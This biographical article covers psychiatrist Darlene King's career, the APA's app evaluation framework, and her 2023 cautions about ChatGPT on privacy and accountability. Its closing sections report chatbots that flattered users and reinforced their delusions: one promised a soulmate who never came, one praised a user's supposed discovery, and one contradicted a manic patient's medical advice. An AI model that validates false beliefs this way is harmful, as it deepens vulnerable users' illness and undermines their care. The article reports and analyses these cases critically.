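# Darlene King: psychiatrist, informatics physician and chair of the American Psychiatric Association's technology committee

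## From mechanical engineering to the APA's technology committee, up to 2023

Darlene King is a psychiatrist and assistant professor at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. She is also a physician informaticist, a doctor who helps shape a hospital's software, at Parkland Health, Dallas County's public hospital system. By June 2023 she chaired the technology committee of the American Psychiatric Association (APA), the US professional body for psychiatrists. The committee answers questions about technology from APA members and outside organizations, which is probably the main reason psychiatrists and reporters ask King about chatbots. It helps that she trained as an engineer before becoming a doctor.

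King's second specialty is clinical informatics, the medical field concerned with how clinicians design and use health data and software, such as electronic records. The chatbots she gives advice about, including ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce language from large amounts of text. Much of her advice depends on HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which governs how US health care providers and their contractors handle identifiable patient information. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information, so it may protect what a patient types into a hospital's portal but not the same sentence typed into an app from a phone's app store.

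### Training and early research

King earned a degree in mechanical engineering at the University of Texas at Austin and then attended medical school at UT Southwestern from 2013 to 2018. According to her clinical profile at UT Southwestern Medical Center, *Darlene King, M.D.*, she studied at the University of Texas's School of Biomedical Informatics in Houston in 2018–2019 and did her psychiatry residency (supervised hospital training to become a specialist) at UT Southwestern from 2018 to 2022. The dates overlap, so she did the informatics study, which earned her a certificate, early in her residency. She founded the Psychiatry Resident Technology Interest Group as a resident and was chief resident in her final year.

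King's first research was on imaging burns. She co-wrote four papers on the subject between 2015 and 2017, while she was a medical student, and was first author of the earliest, in the journal *Burns*. A surgeon treating a deep burn has to cut away dead tissue and stop at living tissue, but the boundary is hard to see. Multispectral imaging photographs the wound at several wavelengths of light. Blood, water and damaged tissue absorb each wavelength differently, so the pattern can help show which tissue is still alive. Photoplethysmography, the other technique in these papers, detects small changes in reflected or transmitted light as blood pulses through tissue. The clip on a hospital patient's finger uses the same technique.

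The *Burns* paper used multispectral imaging to follow each stage of the surgical removal of burned tissue in pigs. A 2016 paper applied both techniques to an animal model of tangential excision, in which the surgeon shaves the burn off in thin layers. Another 2016 paper surveyed imaging methods for assessing burns, and a 2017 paper assessed a photoplethysmography device on artificial materials that imitate living tissue. Because the experiments used animals and artificial materials, they do not show whether the imaging improves surgery for patients. J. E. Thatcher, J. J. Squiers and J. M. DiMaio co-authored all four papers, which suggests a single research group, but UT Southwestern's list of King's publications does not identify the laboratory or company where the group worked.

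During residency King turned to a question closer to psychiatry, whether galectin-3, a blood protein that marks inflammation, is associated with depression. She and nine co-authors published a 2020 paper on galectin-3 and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In 2021 she was first of fourteen authors on a paper in the *Journal of Affective Disorders* about the marker's relationship with the severity of depressive symptoms in a large community sample, meaning people from the general population and not only patients in treatment. UT Southwestern's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size or direction of any association. Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, since inflammation might worsen mood, depression might raise inflammation through poor sleep or weight gain, or another illness might do both.

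### How the APA evaluates an app

King came to the technology committee through work on smartphone apps. *Methods for Navigating the Mobile Mental Health App Landscape for Clinical Use* (King, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of mental health and wellness apps at more than 10,000. Some of them do harm, and the review cites an earlier study of apps for bipolar disorder that found advice to drink "a shot of liquor" to get to sleep during a manic episode. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not regulate general wellness apps and chooses not to enforce its rules on many medical apps that it considers low-risk. It does regulate software that diagnoses or treats disease, but King and colleagues warn that even FDA approval does not prove an app's quality.

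The APA's app evaluation model is a list of questions for a psychiatrist and patient to work through before they choose an app. John Torous's digital psychiatry laboratory at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center built it by collecting 961 questions from 45 existing evaluation schemes, removing duplicates, and sorting the remaining 357 into a pyramid of five levels. The working version was far shorter. King and colleagues date the model to 2019, but an early form of the questions was on the association's website by 2017, according to the APA's newspaper, Psychiatric News. Steven Chan, a psychiatrist who worked on the questions, pointed to the privacy policy as a quick way to narrow the choice, because only 19 percent of the apps in a study of diabetes apps had a written one.

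A user starts at the bottom of the pyramid and can stop as soon as an answer is bad enough to rule out the app. For example, there is no need to study the clinical evidence for an app if its developer won't disclose what it does with patients' data.

In December 2019 the APA brought a panel to Washington for two days to revise the framework. *Mental Health App Evaluation* (Lagan, Emerson, King and colleagues, 2021) describes the meeting. The APA's health technology committee and two panel leaders had reviewed 71 applicants, and the final group of 16 included five representatives of psychiatry, two peer support specialists, two students or trainees, and people from psychology, nursing, social work and informatics. The panel used a modified Delphi procedure, in which experts discuss a question in repeated rounds until they agree. In the first round they agreed to keep the pyramid, in the next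 they adjusted its levels, and in the last they clarified the questions and expanded them from 27 to 36.

| Step | Name before the meeting | Name after the meeting | A question from the APA's current list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background information | Accessibility and background | Does the app work offline? |
| 2 | Risk: privacy and security | Privacy and security | What third parties does the app share data with? |
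| 3 | Evidence | Clinical foundation | Does the app appear to do what it claims to do? |
| 4 | Ease of use | Usability | Is it customizable? |
| 5 | Interoperability | Data integration toward therapeutic goal | Do you own your data? |

Two of the new names reflect substantive changes. The panel put access at the base because an app is useless, however good its evidence, if it needs a connection the patient lacks or fails with a phone's accessibility features. It changed "evidence" to "clinical foundation" after a debate about how much proof to demand. New apps often have no published trials of their own, and the panel did not want to treat that as a sign of low quality, so it also considered research on the kind of treatment an app offers. That is a reasonable concession, though it gives an untested app some credit for other people's studies.

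The panel also cut the 36 questions down to an eight-question screener for busy clinics. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *The App Evaluation Model*, the screener has two questions on each of the first three steps and one each on usability and data sharing. There is no score or pass mark. An app may suit a particular patient even if it does badly on most levels, and they may not pick one that meets every criterion.

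On the second day, the panel tested the framework on apps. The first, which the panelists evaluated together, was a chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioral therapy, almost three years before ChatGPT. Pairs of panelists then evaluated other apps, and Lagan and colleagues report "strong reliability" within each pair. They give no figure for it, and these panelists had just spent a day rewriting the questions, so clinicians new to the framework may agree less with each other.

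Lagan and colleagues do not say what King contributed. She very likely took part in the meeting, as a second-year resident. The paper has sixteen authors, the same number as the panel had members, and the American Psychiatric Association's *App Advisor*, the website that houses the framework, lists King among its experts.

### One app put through the framework

The panel published 11 sample evaluations. Psychiatric News (2020) presented them with a warning from Torous that the APA was not endorsing any of the apps. The American Psychiatric Association's *CPT Coach* (2020) evaluates an app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder who are in cognitive processing therapy, a talk therapy that addresses beliefs resulting from trauma. The reviewers are anonymous, so King may or may not have been one of them.

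CPT Coach did well at the start of the review. The US Department of Veterans Affairs owns it, it is free, and it runs on iPhones and Android phones. Its privacy results were mixed. The app keeps a patient's notes about the trauma on the phone and sends out only anonymous usage data, which the patient can switch off. However, the reviewers could not find out which company receives that data or what security the app uses. They also found no feature for responding to a patient in danger. The app neither asks about suicidal thoughts nor offers information on self-harm, which is a serious gap in an app for people at high risk.

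The therapy behind the app has good evidence, but the reviewers found no study of the app itself. The panel in Washington had argued over this same situation. The reviewers thought the app was easy to use, if "clunky" in places. CPT Coach is meant for use with a therapist, but in the last step the reviewers found no way to export the patient's work to one. An overall rating could easily have hidden this problem.

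The evaluation is dated May 2020 but mentions an iPhone update from that September, so someone evidently revised it within months. Apps change constantly, which is one of the APA's reasons for refusing to grade them. It is also a weakness of the approach, because clinicians have to repeat their evaluations. King and colleagues concede that evaluations take time and that clinicians struggle to make them routine. They suggest searchable databases of evaluated apps, or staff called digital navigators who keep an approved list for a clinic. They would also like the US government to adopt a modified version of such a framework as a minimum standard.

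Use of the framework has still grown. New York City's health department and Vinfen, a community mental health organization, built app libraries with it. Psychiatric News reported more than 7,000 users of the evaluation model in the year to June 2024. An update in April 2025 added questions about health equity and the use of AI.

### What King told psychiatrists about apps

In September 2021, *APA App Advisor*, a question-and-answer column in Psychiatric News, featured King as its panelist of the month. She advised discussing an app much like a medication, by going over its risks and benefits, and making clear that using it is voluntary. The risks differ from those of a medication because most apps have no FDA approval, many have no evidence behind them, and a company may sell what a patient types. King saw the benefits as fairly modest and specific: tracking mood, keeping a journal, or working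 on a single symptom such as poor sleep. Since an app only helps people who keep using it, she suggested reminders and small rewards for the first week.

The 2021 column was imprecise about HIPAA. King wrote in one answer that medical apps must comply with the law, and in the next that apps for the most part do not have to. She and her colleagues were more careful in their 2023 review. They explained that HIPAA does not count every app as a "covered entity", the legal term for the providers, insurers and others it binds directly, and that patients should understand the risk to their information whether or not the law applies. A psychiatrist who relied on the first 2021 answer might have wrongly assumed that a "medical" label in the app store guaranteed legal protection.

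### Faculty post, Parkland and the Start-Up Challenge

King joined the UT Southwestern faculty in 2022, straight after residency. She treats adults in general psychiatry, with particular attention to women's mental health, addiction and trauma.

Sources give different titles for King's job at Parkland. The author's note to her June 2023 opinion piece in Psychiatric News, *ChatGPT Not Yet Ready for Clinical Practice*, lists her as deputy medical information officer. UT Southwestern's clinical profile and *AI in Psychiatric Education*, the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' notice for an October 2025 lecture, list her as "Behavioral Health Physician Informaticist". She may have changed jobs, or the hospital may have renamed the one she had.

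UT Southwestern also lists King as a 2022 winner of the Start-Up Challenge run by the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the US agency that funds research on addiction. The contest backs research ideas about substance use that could become companies. It is unclear what King proposed, because UT Southwestern does not name the project and NIDA's overview of its contests lists winning teams for 2020, 2023 and 2024 but none under 2022. King could conceivably have won in the 2021 round, which offered up to ten awards of $10,000 each and whose winners NIDA announced separately.

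### Becoming chair

The Committee on Mental Health Information Technology advises the leaders of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) and produces guidance for its members. The APA's *Committee on Mental Health Information Technology* describes a volunteer job of about two hours a month plus a monthly call. Committee members help write position statements and responses to legislation, and the APA looks for people who know about apps, electronic records, privacy law and artificial intelligence. Terms last three years, and a second term is possible. The description does not cover how the APA picks a chair.

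King was on the committee by September 2021, when she was a fourth-year resident. The opinion piece of 16 June 2023, on whether ChatGPT was ready for psychiatric practice, identifies her as the committee's chair. By then she had worked on the app framework, and the committee had vetted the applicants for the framework's panel, so its members had probably known her work for some time. Her combination of engineering, informatics and psychiatry also fits the expertise the APA asks for. These factors may explain why she was chosen, but this is inference, as neither the APA's description of the committee nor UT Southwestern's profiles give a reason.

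The end date of King's chairmanship is less certain than the start. Her academic profile at UT Southwestern Medical Center, *Darlene King, M.D.*, lists the chairmanship under honors as 2023–2024, but Psychiatric News quoted her as chair in September 2024, and Duke still introduced her that way in October 2025. Most likely nobody updated the entry, and a three-year term from 2023 would fit the later notices. UT Southwestern's clinical profile adds "and Telepsychiatry" to the committee's name, presumably because the committee had worked closely with the APA's separate telepsychiatry committee since 2022.

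Both committees were due to close at the end of the APA's 2026 annual meeting. According to the APA's *Council on Digital Health, Innovation, and Technology*, the committees had recommended that a single council replace them so that the association could respond faster to changes in digital mental health, and the trustees approved the council in July 2025.

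## What King wrote about ChatGPT in 2023

Between June and November 2023, King published an opinion piece, a guide for APA members and a review article on generative AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and psychiatrists were already trying it. King thought it had remarkable potential, but she told colleagues to keep patient information out of public chatbots and to check whatever the software produced. Some of her objections are weaker now, mainly because OpenAI offers versions of ChatGPT for clinicians, but her concerns about accountability remain much more relevant.

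### The June objections

In her opinion piece in Psychiatric News, King compared ChatGPT with social media, which people adopted quickly and only later connected with anxiety and depression. According to King, 16 percent of ChatGPT's training text came from books and news and 84 percent from web pages, which range from Wikipedia to spam and Reddit. Errors or prejudices in that text can carry over into ChatGPT's answers. She described ChatGPT as a way of packaging the internet as it stood before 2021, and thought students had more reliable sources. As one way around the problem, she suggested giving ChatGPT an excerpt from a reliable text and asking for a summary.

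King took the percentages from Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues' *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), but they almost certainly describe GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 developers' paper on the model, lists two collections of books at 8 percent each, or 16 percent in total. Nearly all the rest is web text, including 3 percent from Wikipedia, with no separate category for news. ChatGPT ran on the later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues note that OpenAI developed GPT-3.5 from a model trained on computer code, so GPT-3's proportions probably did not carry over.

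There is some indirect evidence of how far the mix changed. Developers build a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, by repeatedly merging the most common pairs of symbols, so the order of the merges gives clues to the text they used. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimated from these clues that the text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 62.6 percent code, 27.3 percent web pages and 6.8 percent books. GPT-3.5 itself may have learned from a different mixture, because a company can train its tokenizer and its model on different text.

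The percentages also make GPT-3's data seem lower in quality than it was. Its developers filtered their main web collection from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, favoring pages that resembled high-quality text. Another 22 percent of the mix was largely pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, not Reddit posts themselves. The data could still be biased, but King could have made the stronger argument that psychiatrists could not check ChatGPT's sources at all. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI mentioned public and licensed data but declined to give details, citing competition and safety.

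King cited OpenAI's privacy policy, under which the company collected users' conversations, trained its models on them unless users opted out, and could disclose personal information to vendors, affiliates and law enforcement. She advised against using ChatGPT for documentation or any other task involving patient information until there were safeguards for health data.

King's last objection was that it was hard to say who was accountable for a chatbot's mistakes. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, its developer can call this an error within the system's expected margin. But that margin depends partly on people's choices about data and training, and they might have chosen better. King took this point from a paper by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, and added that secrecy about those choices makes blame harder to assign. She also noted that software can influence a decision through what it includes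 or leaves out. She thought regulation might help with all of these problems, but did not propose a particular rule or regulator.

### Hyler's reply on "cheating", and Grabb's call for precision

Psychiatric News paired King's piece with an opposing one by Steven Hyler, a professor emeritus of psychiatry at Columbia University. Hyler's piece had appeared online eight days earlier, and King evidently had it in mind when she mentioned colleagues who wanted students to use ChatGPT.

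In *Is It Cheating to Use Chat GPT-4 in the Clinical Practice of Psychiatry?* (2023), Hyler reported that a team at Columbia had compared GPT-4's answers with a "gold standard" set of psychiatric questions and answers available online and found them accurate about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Hyler mainly argued that outside help is cheating in an exam but not in medical practice, where no rule forbids it and patients benefit when a doctor uses every resource. Hyler cited a diagnostic standard that the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed in 1983, under which expert clinicians follow a patient over time and draw on all available data, including family members' accounts and laboratory results. Hyler therefore questioned why trainees should have to work from memory. Hyler imagined two groups answering psychiatry exam questions, one with technology and one without, and asked which would score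 higher and which would become better physicians.

The point about cheating is convincing, because a psychiatrist who looks up a drug interaction is doing the job properly. The accuracy figure is weaker support, because a tool that is wrong a fifth to nearly a third of the time is risky for a trainee who cannot tell which answers are wrong. The test questions were also online, so GPT-4's training data may have included them. In the imagined experiment, the group with the technology would probably score higher that day but might learn less.

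Hyler and King disagreed less than the pairing implied. Hyler acknowledged that GPT-4 invents answers, and wrote that physicians must stay accountable and not rely on it alone. Hyler did not discuss what happens to patients' information, and King did not discuss the test results. They differed over timing, with Hyler wanting trainees to start learning with the tool immediately, despite its faults, and King wanting better sources, privacy protections and more robust models first.

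Declan Grabb, then a psychiatry resident at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, thought the debate was too vague. In a letter, *Use of AI in Psychiatry*, Grabb welcomed Hyler's enthusiasm for AI in education but pointed out that biased training data would probably produce biased answers. In a longer article in August 2023, *Harnessing AI for Psychiatric Use Requires More Nuanced Discussion*, Grabb complained that physicians wrote about "ChatGPT" as if it were the only language model and had only one version. A search of PubMed, the medical literature database, returned 854 results for ChatGPT and 27 for Google's PaLM-2.

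Grabb wanted authors to name the model and version and to understand its settings, including "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary. Grabb recommended low variability in psychiatry for safety and consistency, although a model can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Grabb also blamed some poor test results on researchers who had pasted in exam questions without giving the model a role, clear steps or worked examples. That is a fair defense of the software in a study, but it is a reason for caution in a clinic, where a busy psychiatrist will often type a careless question.

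The article did not mention King, but her training-data figure is a good example of the problem, because she had applied GPT-3's numbers to ChatGPT without naming a version. Grabb also objected to blanket statements that psychiatrists cannot use ChatGPT. King's headline came close to such a statement, though she accepted using ChatGPT to summarize reliable texts.

### The August webinar and the October guide

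In August 2023 King led an APA webinar on AI with Khatiya Moon, a psychiatrist on the technology committee, and Abby Worthen, the APA's deputy director of digital health. King summarized it for members that October in *AI in Psychiatry* (2023). The APA prefers "AI" to stand for "augmented intelligence", to stress that software should assist human judgment, not replace it.

King advised clinicians to assume that a chatbot's output might be wrong or biased, and to check its references in particular, because they were often fabricated. She wanted new tests of how well specific models perform in psychiatry. She also wanted psychiatrists to warn patients that chatbots do not keep health questions confidential, and to tell them if AI plays a part in clinical decisions.

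The October legal advice was firmer than anything in the June piece. Psychiatrists had to follow HIPAA in every use of AI, because companies store what users type and the information could leak or reach third parties through a sale. Physicians also remain responsible for the care they provide and can be liable if they rely on AI for a treatment decision that harms a patient. King had called accountability hard to determine in June, and by October she had a clear answer for physicians but still none for developers.

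One APA member asked how to use AI for documentation without violating HIPAA or patients' trust. King replied that public chatbots could help a little, but that the risks of a violation or an inaccurate note were too great. A better option might be a business associate agreement with a company that develops generative AI for clinical use. HIPAA requires this contract before a health care provider lets an outside company handle patient information.

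The APA's legal and policy staff had given similar advice that year, strongly recommending against entering any patient data into systems like ChatGPT (*APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*, 2023). They also warned that software that listens to visits and takes notes may handle accents or hearing impairments badly, which could worsen care for patients who have them.

### An example: drafting a visit note

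Suppose a psychiatrist wants a chatbot to turn rough notes from a visit into a full visit note. The patient has depression and has been drinking more since a divorce, and the patient and psychiatrist agreed on a higher dose of an antidepressant.

King's advice rules out pasting the notes into an ordinary ChatGPT account. The notes would go to OpenAI's servers without a contract that binds the company under HIPAA. Deleting the patient's name may not be enough, because the divorce, the drinking and the date of the visit could still identify the patient. The psychiatrist could safely ask for a blank template, since that request contains nothing about the patient.

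A business associate agreement lets a psychiatrist send the notes themselves, and the company takes on legal duties to protect them, but many duties stay with the customer. Under OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which covers its programming interface and some of its enterprise and education accounts, customers must secure their own devices, keep patient information out of support requests, and not use the service to maintain official patient records. The psychiatrist would therefore have to move the finished note into the clinic's electronic record. OpenAI also lists features that customers should consider switching off, and makes them solely liable for any HIPAA breach that results from leaving one on.

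The draft might state that the patient denied having suicidal thoughts when the psychiatrist never asked. The agreement wouldn't help, because it covers privacy, not accuracy, so the psychiatrist has to catch the error before signing the note. If the psychiatrist later relies on that sentence to postpone a safety assessment and the patient is harmed, the psychiatrist can be liable, according to King's guide. A court might also blame the developer or the hospital, but King did not discuss how they would share responsibility. She would also expect the psychiatrist to be open with the patient about using the software.

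### The review article and the survey of psychiatrists

King's third publication, a review titled *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care* (King, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *Current Psychiatry Reports* on 30 November 2023. The MEDLINE record lists her first among seven authors and gives her UT Southwestern address, so this is not the work of another "King DR". The review explained how GPT-4 and similar models work, described new uses for them and offered initial guidance to the field. It extended the June piece and drew on some of the same sources. Its reference list marks the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the paper on accountability and a paper on the APA's app evaluation model as especially important.

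Some psychiatrists were already using ChatGPT without waiting for guidance. Charlotte Blease, Abigail Worthen and John Torous surveyed 138 APA-affiliated psychiatrists and found that 44 percent had used ChatGPT-3.5 to help answer clinical questions and 33 percent had used GPT-4. Seventy percent at least somewhat agreed that the tools made, or would make, documentation more efficient, though King had advised against using public chatbots for this purpose. Three-quarters expected most of their patients to consult a chatbot before first seeing a doctor.

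These figures probably overstate how common the tools were. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Psychiatrists Desire More Training in How to Use AI in Practice* (2024), Blease and colleagues invited more than 800 people who had attended an APA webinar on AI in August 2023, evidently the one King led, and only 18 percent responded. People who sign up for a webinar on AI are more likely than their colleagues to have tried it. Many respondents may also have used ChatGPT without breaking King's privacy rule, since a clinical question doesn't have to include patient information. The respondents were cautious in some ways. Only 21 percent agreed that the tools improved or would improve diagnostic accuracy, and about 90 percent thought clinicians needed more training and support.

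### How the objections look in 2026

King's objection to ChatGPT's sources has weakened the most. ChatGPT no longer depends on an old snapshot of the internet, because it can search the web. In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which Quartz (2026) reported can search millions of peer-reviewed publications. This resembles King's 2023 workaround, except that the software now finds the reliable text itself. King had also asked for better tests, and OpenAI released a benchmark of clinicians' tasks, HealthBench Professional, alongside the product. Neowin's *OpenAI launches 'ChatGPT for Clinicians' to streamline medical workflows* reports that the product's GPT-5.4 model scored 59.0, higher than responses written by physicians. This result is much stronger than Hyler's in 2023, but it concerns clinical work in general, and King had asked for tests specific to psychiatry.

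Whether the privacy objection applies now depends on the version of ChatGPT. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare for hospitals and other organizations. OpenAI offers these customers a business associate agreement and does not train its models on their data. Verified US physicians, including psychiatrists in small practices, can use ChatGPT for Clinicians free of charge and sign an agreement individually (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*). OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the products such an agreement can cover.

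| Version of ChatGPT | Intended users | Can an agreement cover patient information? |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus and Pro | The public | No |
| Business | Companies | No |
| Health in ChatGPT | People managing their own health | No |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Individual US clinicians | Yes |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Hospitals and other health organizations | Yes |
| Enterprise with Regulated Workspace | Larger organizations | Yes |

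Even in the covered versions, the agreement excludes some features, including "improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats. A psychiatrist who enters patient details with that feature on loses the protection. The agreement now covers web search, and OpenAI does not pass queries from these versions to outside search companies.

King's warning about patient confidentiality still stands. In July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* that US users could connect their medical records to the consumer version. HIPAA Journal had already explained that OpenAI will not sign a business associate agreement with users of its consumer health product under any circumstances. A psychiatrist who uses it for a patient's note would be making the mistake King described in 2023.

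Opinion on documentation has moved in the direction King anticipated. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2026) analyzed written comments from 354 mental health professionals in several countries, who accepted AI for documentation and reports but had strong reservations about using it in therapy. They also worried about confidentiality and about clinicians losing skills, which is a problem for Hyler's view that trainees should use every tool available. AI use has also grown across medicine, with 81 percent of physicians using it professionally in an American Medical Association survey cited in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, more than double the share in 2023. That survey covered every specialty and any kind of AI, so it does not show how far psychiatrists' use has risen above 44 percent.

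The objection about undisclosed training data probably stands, although there is less evidence for it. In 2024 researchers were still trying to infer the contents of training data from tokenizers. In 2026 NASMHPD, the association of US state mental health directors, still listed model transparency among its concerns in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services*. Citations reduce the problem because a psychiatrist can check the cited papers, but they do not reveal what biases the model learned in training.

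Progress on standards has also been slow. A Psychiatric News special report, *Are You Ready for Generative AI in Psychiatric Practice?* (2024), described a field with no clear definition of safety for mental health AI and no certification comparable to the licensing of human therapists.

Accountability may matter more now than when King raised it, because the software does more. In September, Broderick (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records* that health organizations would be able to link ChatGPT to their records. In November, OpenAI introduced agents that can carry out work across different health care programs (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). A psychiatrist can read a draft note before signing it, but will find it harder to review every step an agent takes. OpenAI still tells clinicians that they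 are responsible for all care decisions, which was King's rule in October 2023. That rule does not address her complaint in June of that year that developers' choices cause some of the errors.

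## Talks and interviews on patients who consult chatbots, 2024 to 2026

King's 2023 articles were mainly about psychiatrists who use chatbots. By 2026 she was also talking about patients who use them, including some who brought ChatGPT's opinions to their appointments with her. She said she had not seen AI directly worsen anyone's symptoms, but she said it can amplify what a user wants to hear. Later research mostly fits that view, but it describes a few patients for whom a chatbot may have done more than amplify what they wanted to hear.

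### Courses and lectures

On 24 April 2024 King gave a one-hour talk at an online conference of the American Psychiatric Association (APA). The APA has offered the recording as a course, *Considerations & Guidance for the Use of Generative AI in Psychiatry* (2024), since December 2024, and added a free version in May 2025. The APA's short summary paraphrases her points without quoting her.

Several of the points, including bias, liability and HIPAA, were familiar from 2023. King also warned about copyright and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. A psychiatrist who finds no mistakes in a program's first thirty summaries may only skim the next one. This weakens King's main safeguard, human oversight, because people check less carefully as software becomes more reliable. She also wanted clinicians to be transparent with patients and get their consent before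 using AI, and she wanted mental health professionals to help develop the tools.

King's second APA talk, *Augmented Intelligence in Psychiatric Education*, dates from November 2024 and covered ways to teach trainees about AI and the biases of AI teaching tools. She lectured at Duke on psychiatric education on 9 October 2025, but the notice from the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences does not describe what she said. It mentions an editorial she wrote with Howard Liu and Adam Brenner to introduce a special issue of the journal *Academic Psychiatry* on AI.

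The day before the Duke lecture, King co-hosted an online symposium on AI ethics at UT Southwestern. She and Prapti Mody, who directs graduate education initiatives there, had taken over the center's Ethics in AI Interest Group earlier that year. According to UT Southwestern's *Ethics in AI*, 130 people attended. King gave an early talk, "Defining AI," and she and Mody closed the event by leading a discussion of principles for using AI in health systems. Other speakers covered the center's own AI tools, clinical research and research misconduct.

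In 2026, the group turned the recordings of the first symposium into an online course, *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, instead of holding a second symposium. King directs the course, which opened in June. Participants practice deciding whether to use an AI tool, pause it or ask for a review, and learn how to document a concern and whom to tell.

### What King's patients show her

King's fullest public comments on patients' use of chatbots are in two pieces on the medical news site HCPLive. The first, the feature *Your Patient's New Therapist Is an AI. Now What?* (30 March 2026), notes that Americans sometimes wait three to six months for mental health care. It paraphrases King as comparing AI therapy to getting mental health advice from a friend, who may well give bad advice.

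The comparison is useful because psychiatrists usually ask what a patient's friends said rather than forbid the patient from talking to them. But a friend may notice things that a chatbot misses. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about the same symptom 20 times a day. Most friends would notice the repetition. Each of ChatGPT's answers is sensible, but together they may make her anxiety worse.

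King described her patients' use of ChatGPT in an HCPLive interview, *Clinicians Encounter Patient Use of AI for Mental Health* (14 April 2026). During a visit, one patient asked ChatGPT about the medication King was offering. Others sent her ChatGPT's assessment of their medication plan through the chart's messaging system, or gave her a printout of the whole conversation. King usually reads these conversations and discusses them with the patient. Sometimes ChatGPT's answer matches her plan, which can help the patient understand and accept it.

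Reading the whole conversation is worth the time because the chatbot's answer depends on what the patient typed. Someone who asks only whether a drug is dangerous may get a list of side effects and nothing about the risks of leaving the illness untreated. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that in some reported cases the clinician knew the patient had used a chatbot but not what the patient had told it.

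King also described patients who used ChatGPT to dispute a diagnosis. She recalled hearing "ChatGPT has known me for 2 years" from a patient who said it disagreed with a schizophrenia diagnosis and had suggested other conditions. King said such cases call for a careful discussion of the patient's symptoms and earlier clinical assessments.

Over the two years, ChatGPT had only what the patient chose to type. Many people with schizophrenia do not recognize that they are ill, so they may leave out the symptoms that led to the diagnosis. The diagnostic standard that Hyler cited in 2023 does not rely on the patient's account alone. Still, psychiatrists sometimes get a diagnosis wrong, and reviewing the evidence gives them a chance to find out. HCPLive does not report how the patient responded.

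A disagreement like this can be more dangerous when a patient is acutely ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. His chatbot appeared to have supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

### King's advice to clinicians

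King wants clinicians to ask about AI when they take a routine history, including how often patients use it and what for. The answers can reveal excessive use, or a patient who relies on a chatbot instead of other people. She also warned, as she first had in 2023, that patients may not realize their conversations with AI are not confidential.

The March feature adds that clinicians should ask without judgment. A patient who expects disapproval may not answer honestly. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire that could make King's general questions more specific. It asks whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot, whether they would rather talk to it than to family or friends, and how often they believe it over a human expert. UCSF Magazine quotes Sarma as saying that no single answer is necessarily a problem, but a combination may be.

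### What King said about worsening symptoms

HCPLive reports that King had not seen AI directly worsen symptoms, but she said it could reinforce patients' existing beliefs when these conflicted with clinical recommendations. She explained that when users go to ChatGPT with something they want to hear, "it can amplify that".

King was describing her own experience and did not claim that AI can never make a patient worse. Her published remarks do not mention delusions, although the point about amplification applies to them. The interview appears to be her latest public comment on the subject. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, a June 2026 report on people who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions, does not quote her.

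A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. For instance, a person may believe that someone is plotting against them (a persecutory delusion) or that they have exceptional powers or importance (a grandiose delusion). Delusions are one symptom of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganized thinking. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies it to delusions that develop or deepen alongside heavy chatbot use. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because heavy use may be an early sign of an episode rather than its cause.

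A chatbot that reinforces a delusion has arguably made a symptom worse, because how strongly a patient holds a delusion is part of its severity. It could also do harm indirectly. A patient who becomes convinced that the diagnosis is wrong might stop taking an antipsychotic and relapse. King's use of the word "directly" does not rule this out.

### How agreement can strengthen a delusion

People often test a strange idea by telling someone else, who may look doubtful, ask for evidence or change the subject. A chatbot may instead restate the idea more fluently, praise it and suggest what it might mean. Researchers call this tendency to agree and flatter "sycophancy". The user then returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot uses as context the earlier messages, in which the idea is already accepted as true. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and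 colleagues, 2026) cites cognitive models of psychosis in which an idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it uncritically.

Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, told CBS News about an experience close to what King described. She already believed in past lives when ChatGPT told her that she had lived thousands of them and would soon meet her soulmate, Aven. Small had doubts and asked whether Aven was real, but ChatGPT insisted that she was. Small went to meet Aven at a beach and, about a month later, at a bookstore. She stopped believing when nobody came the second time. She said she had wanted to believe it because it was everything she had dreamed of.

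"Amplify" fits Chad Nicholls's account less well, because in it the false belief came from ChatGPT. He asked ChatGPT for parenting advice, and the conversation moved on to his childhood trauma. After hours of this, he said, the chatbot told him he had discovered a new way to train AI. He may have welcomed the praise, and he spent six months and a lot of money on the idea.

### Evidence from chat logs

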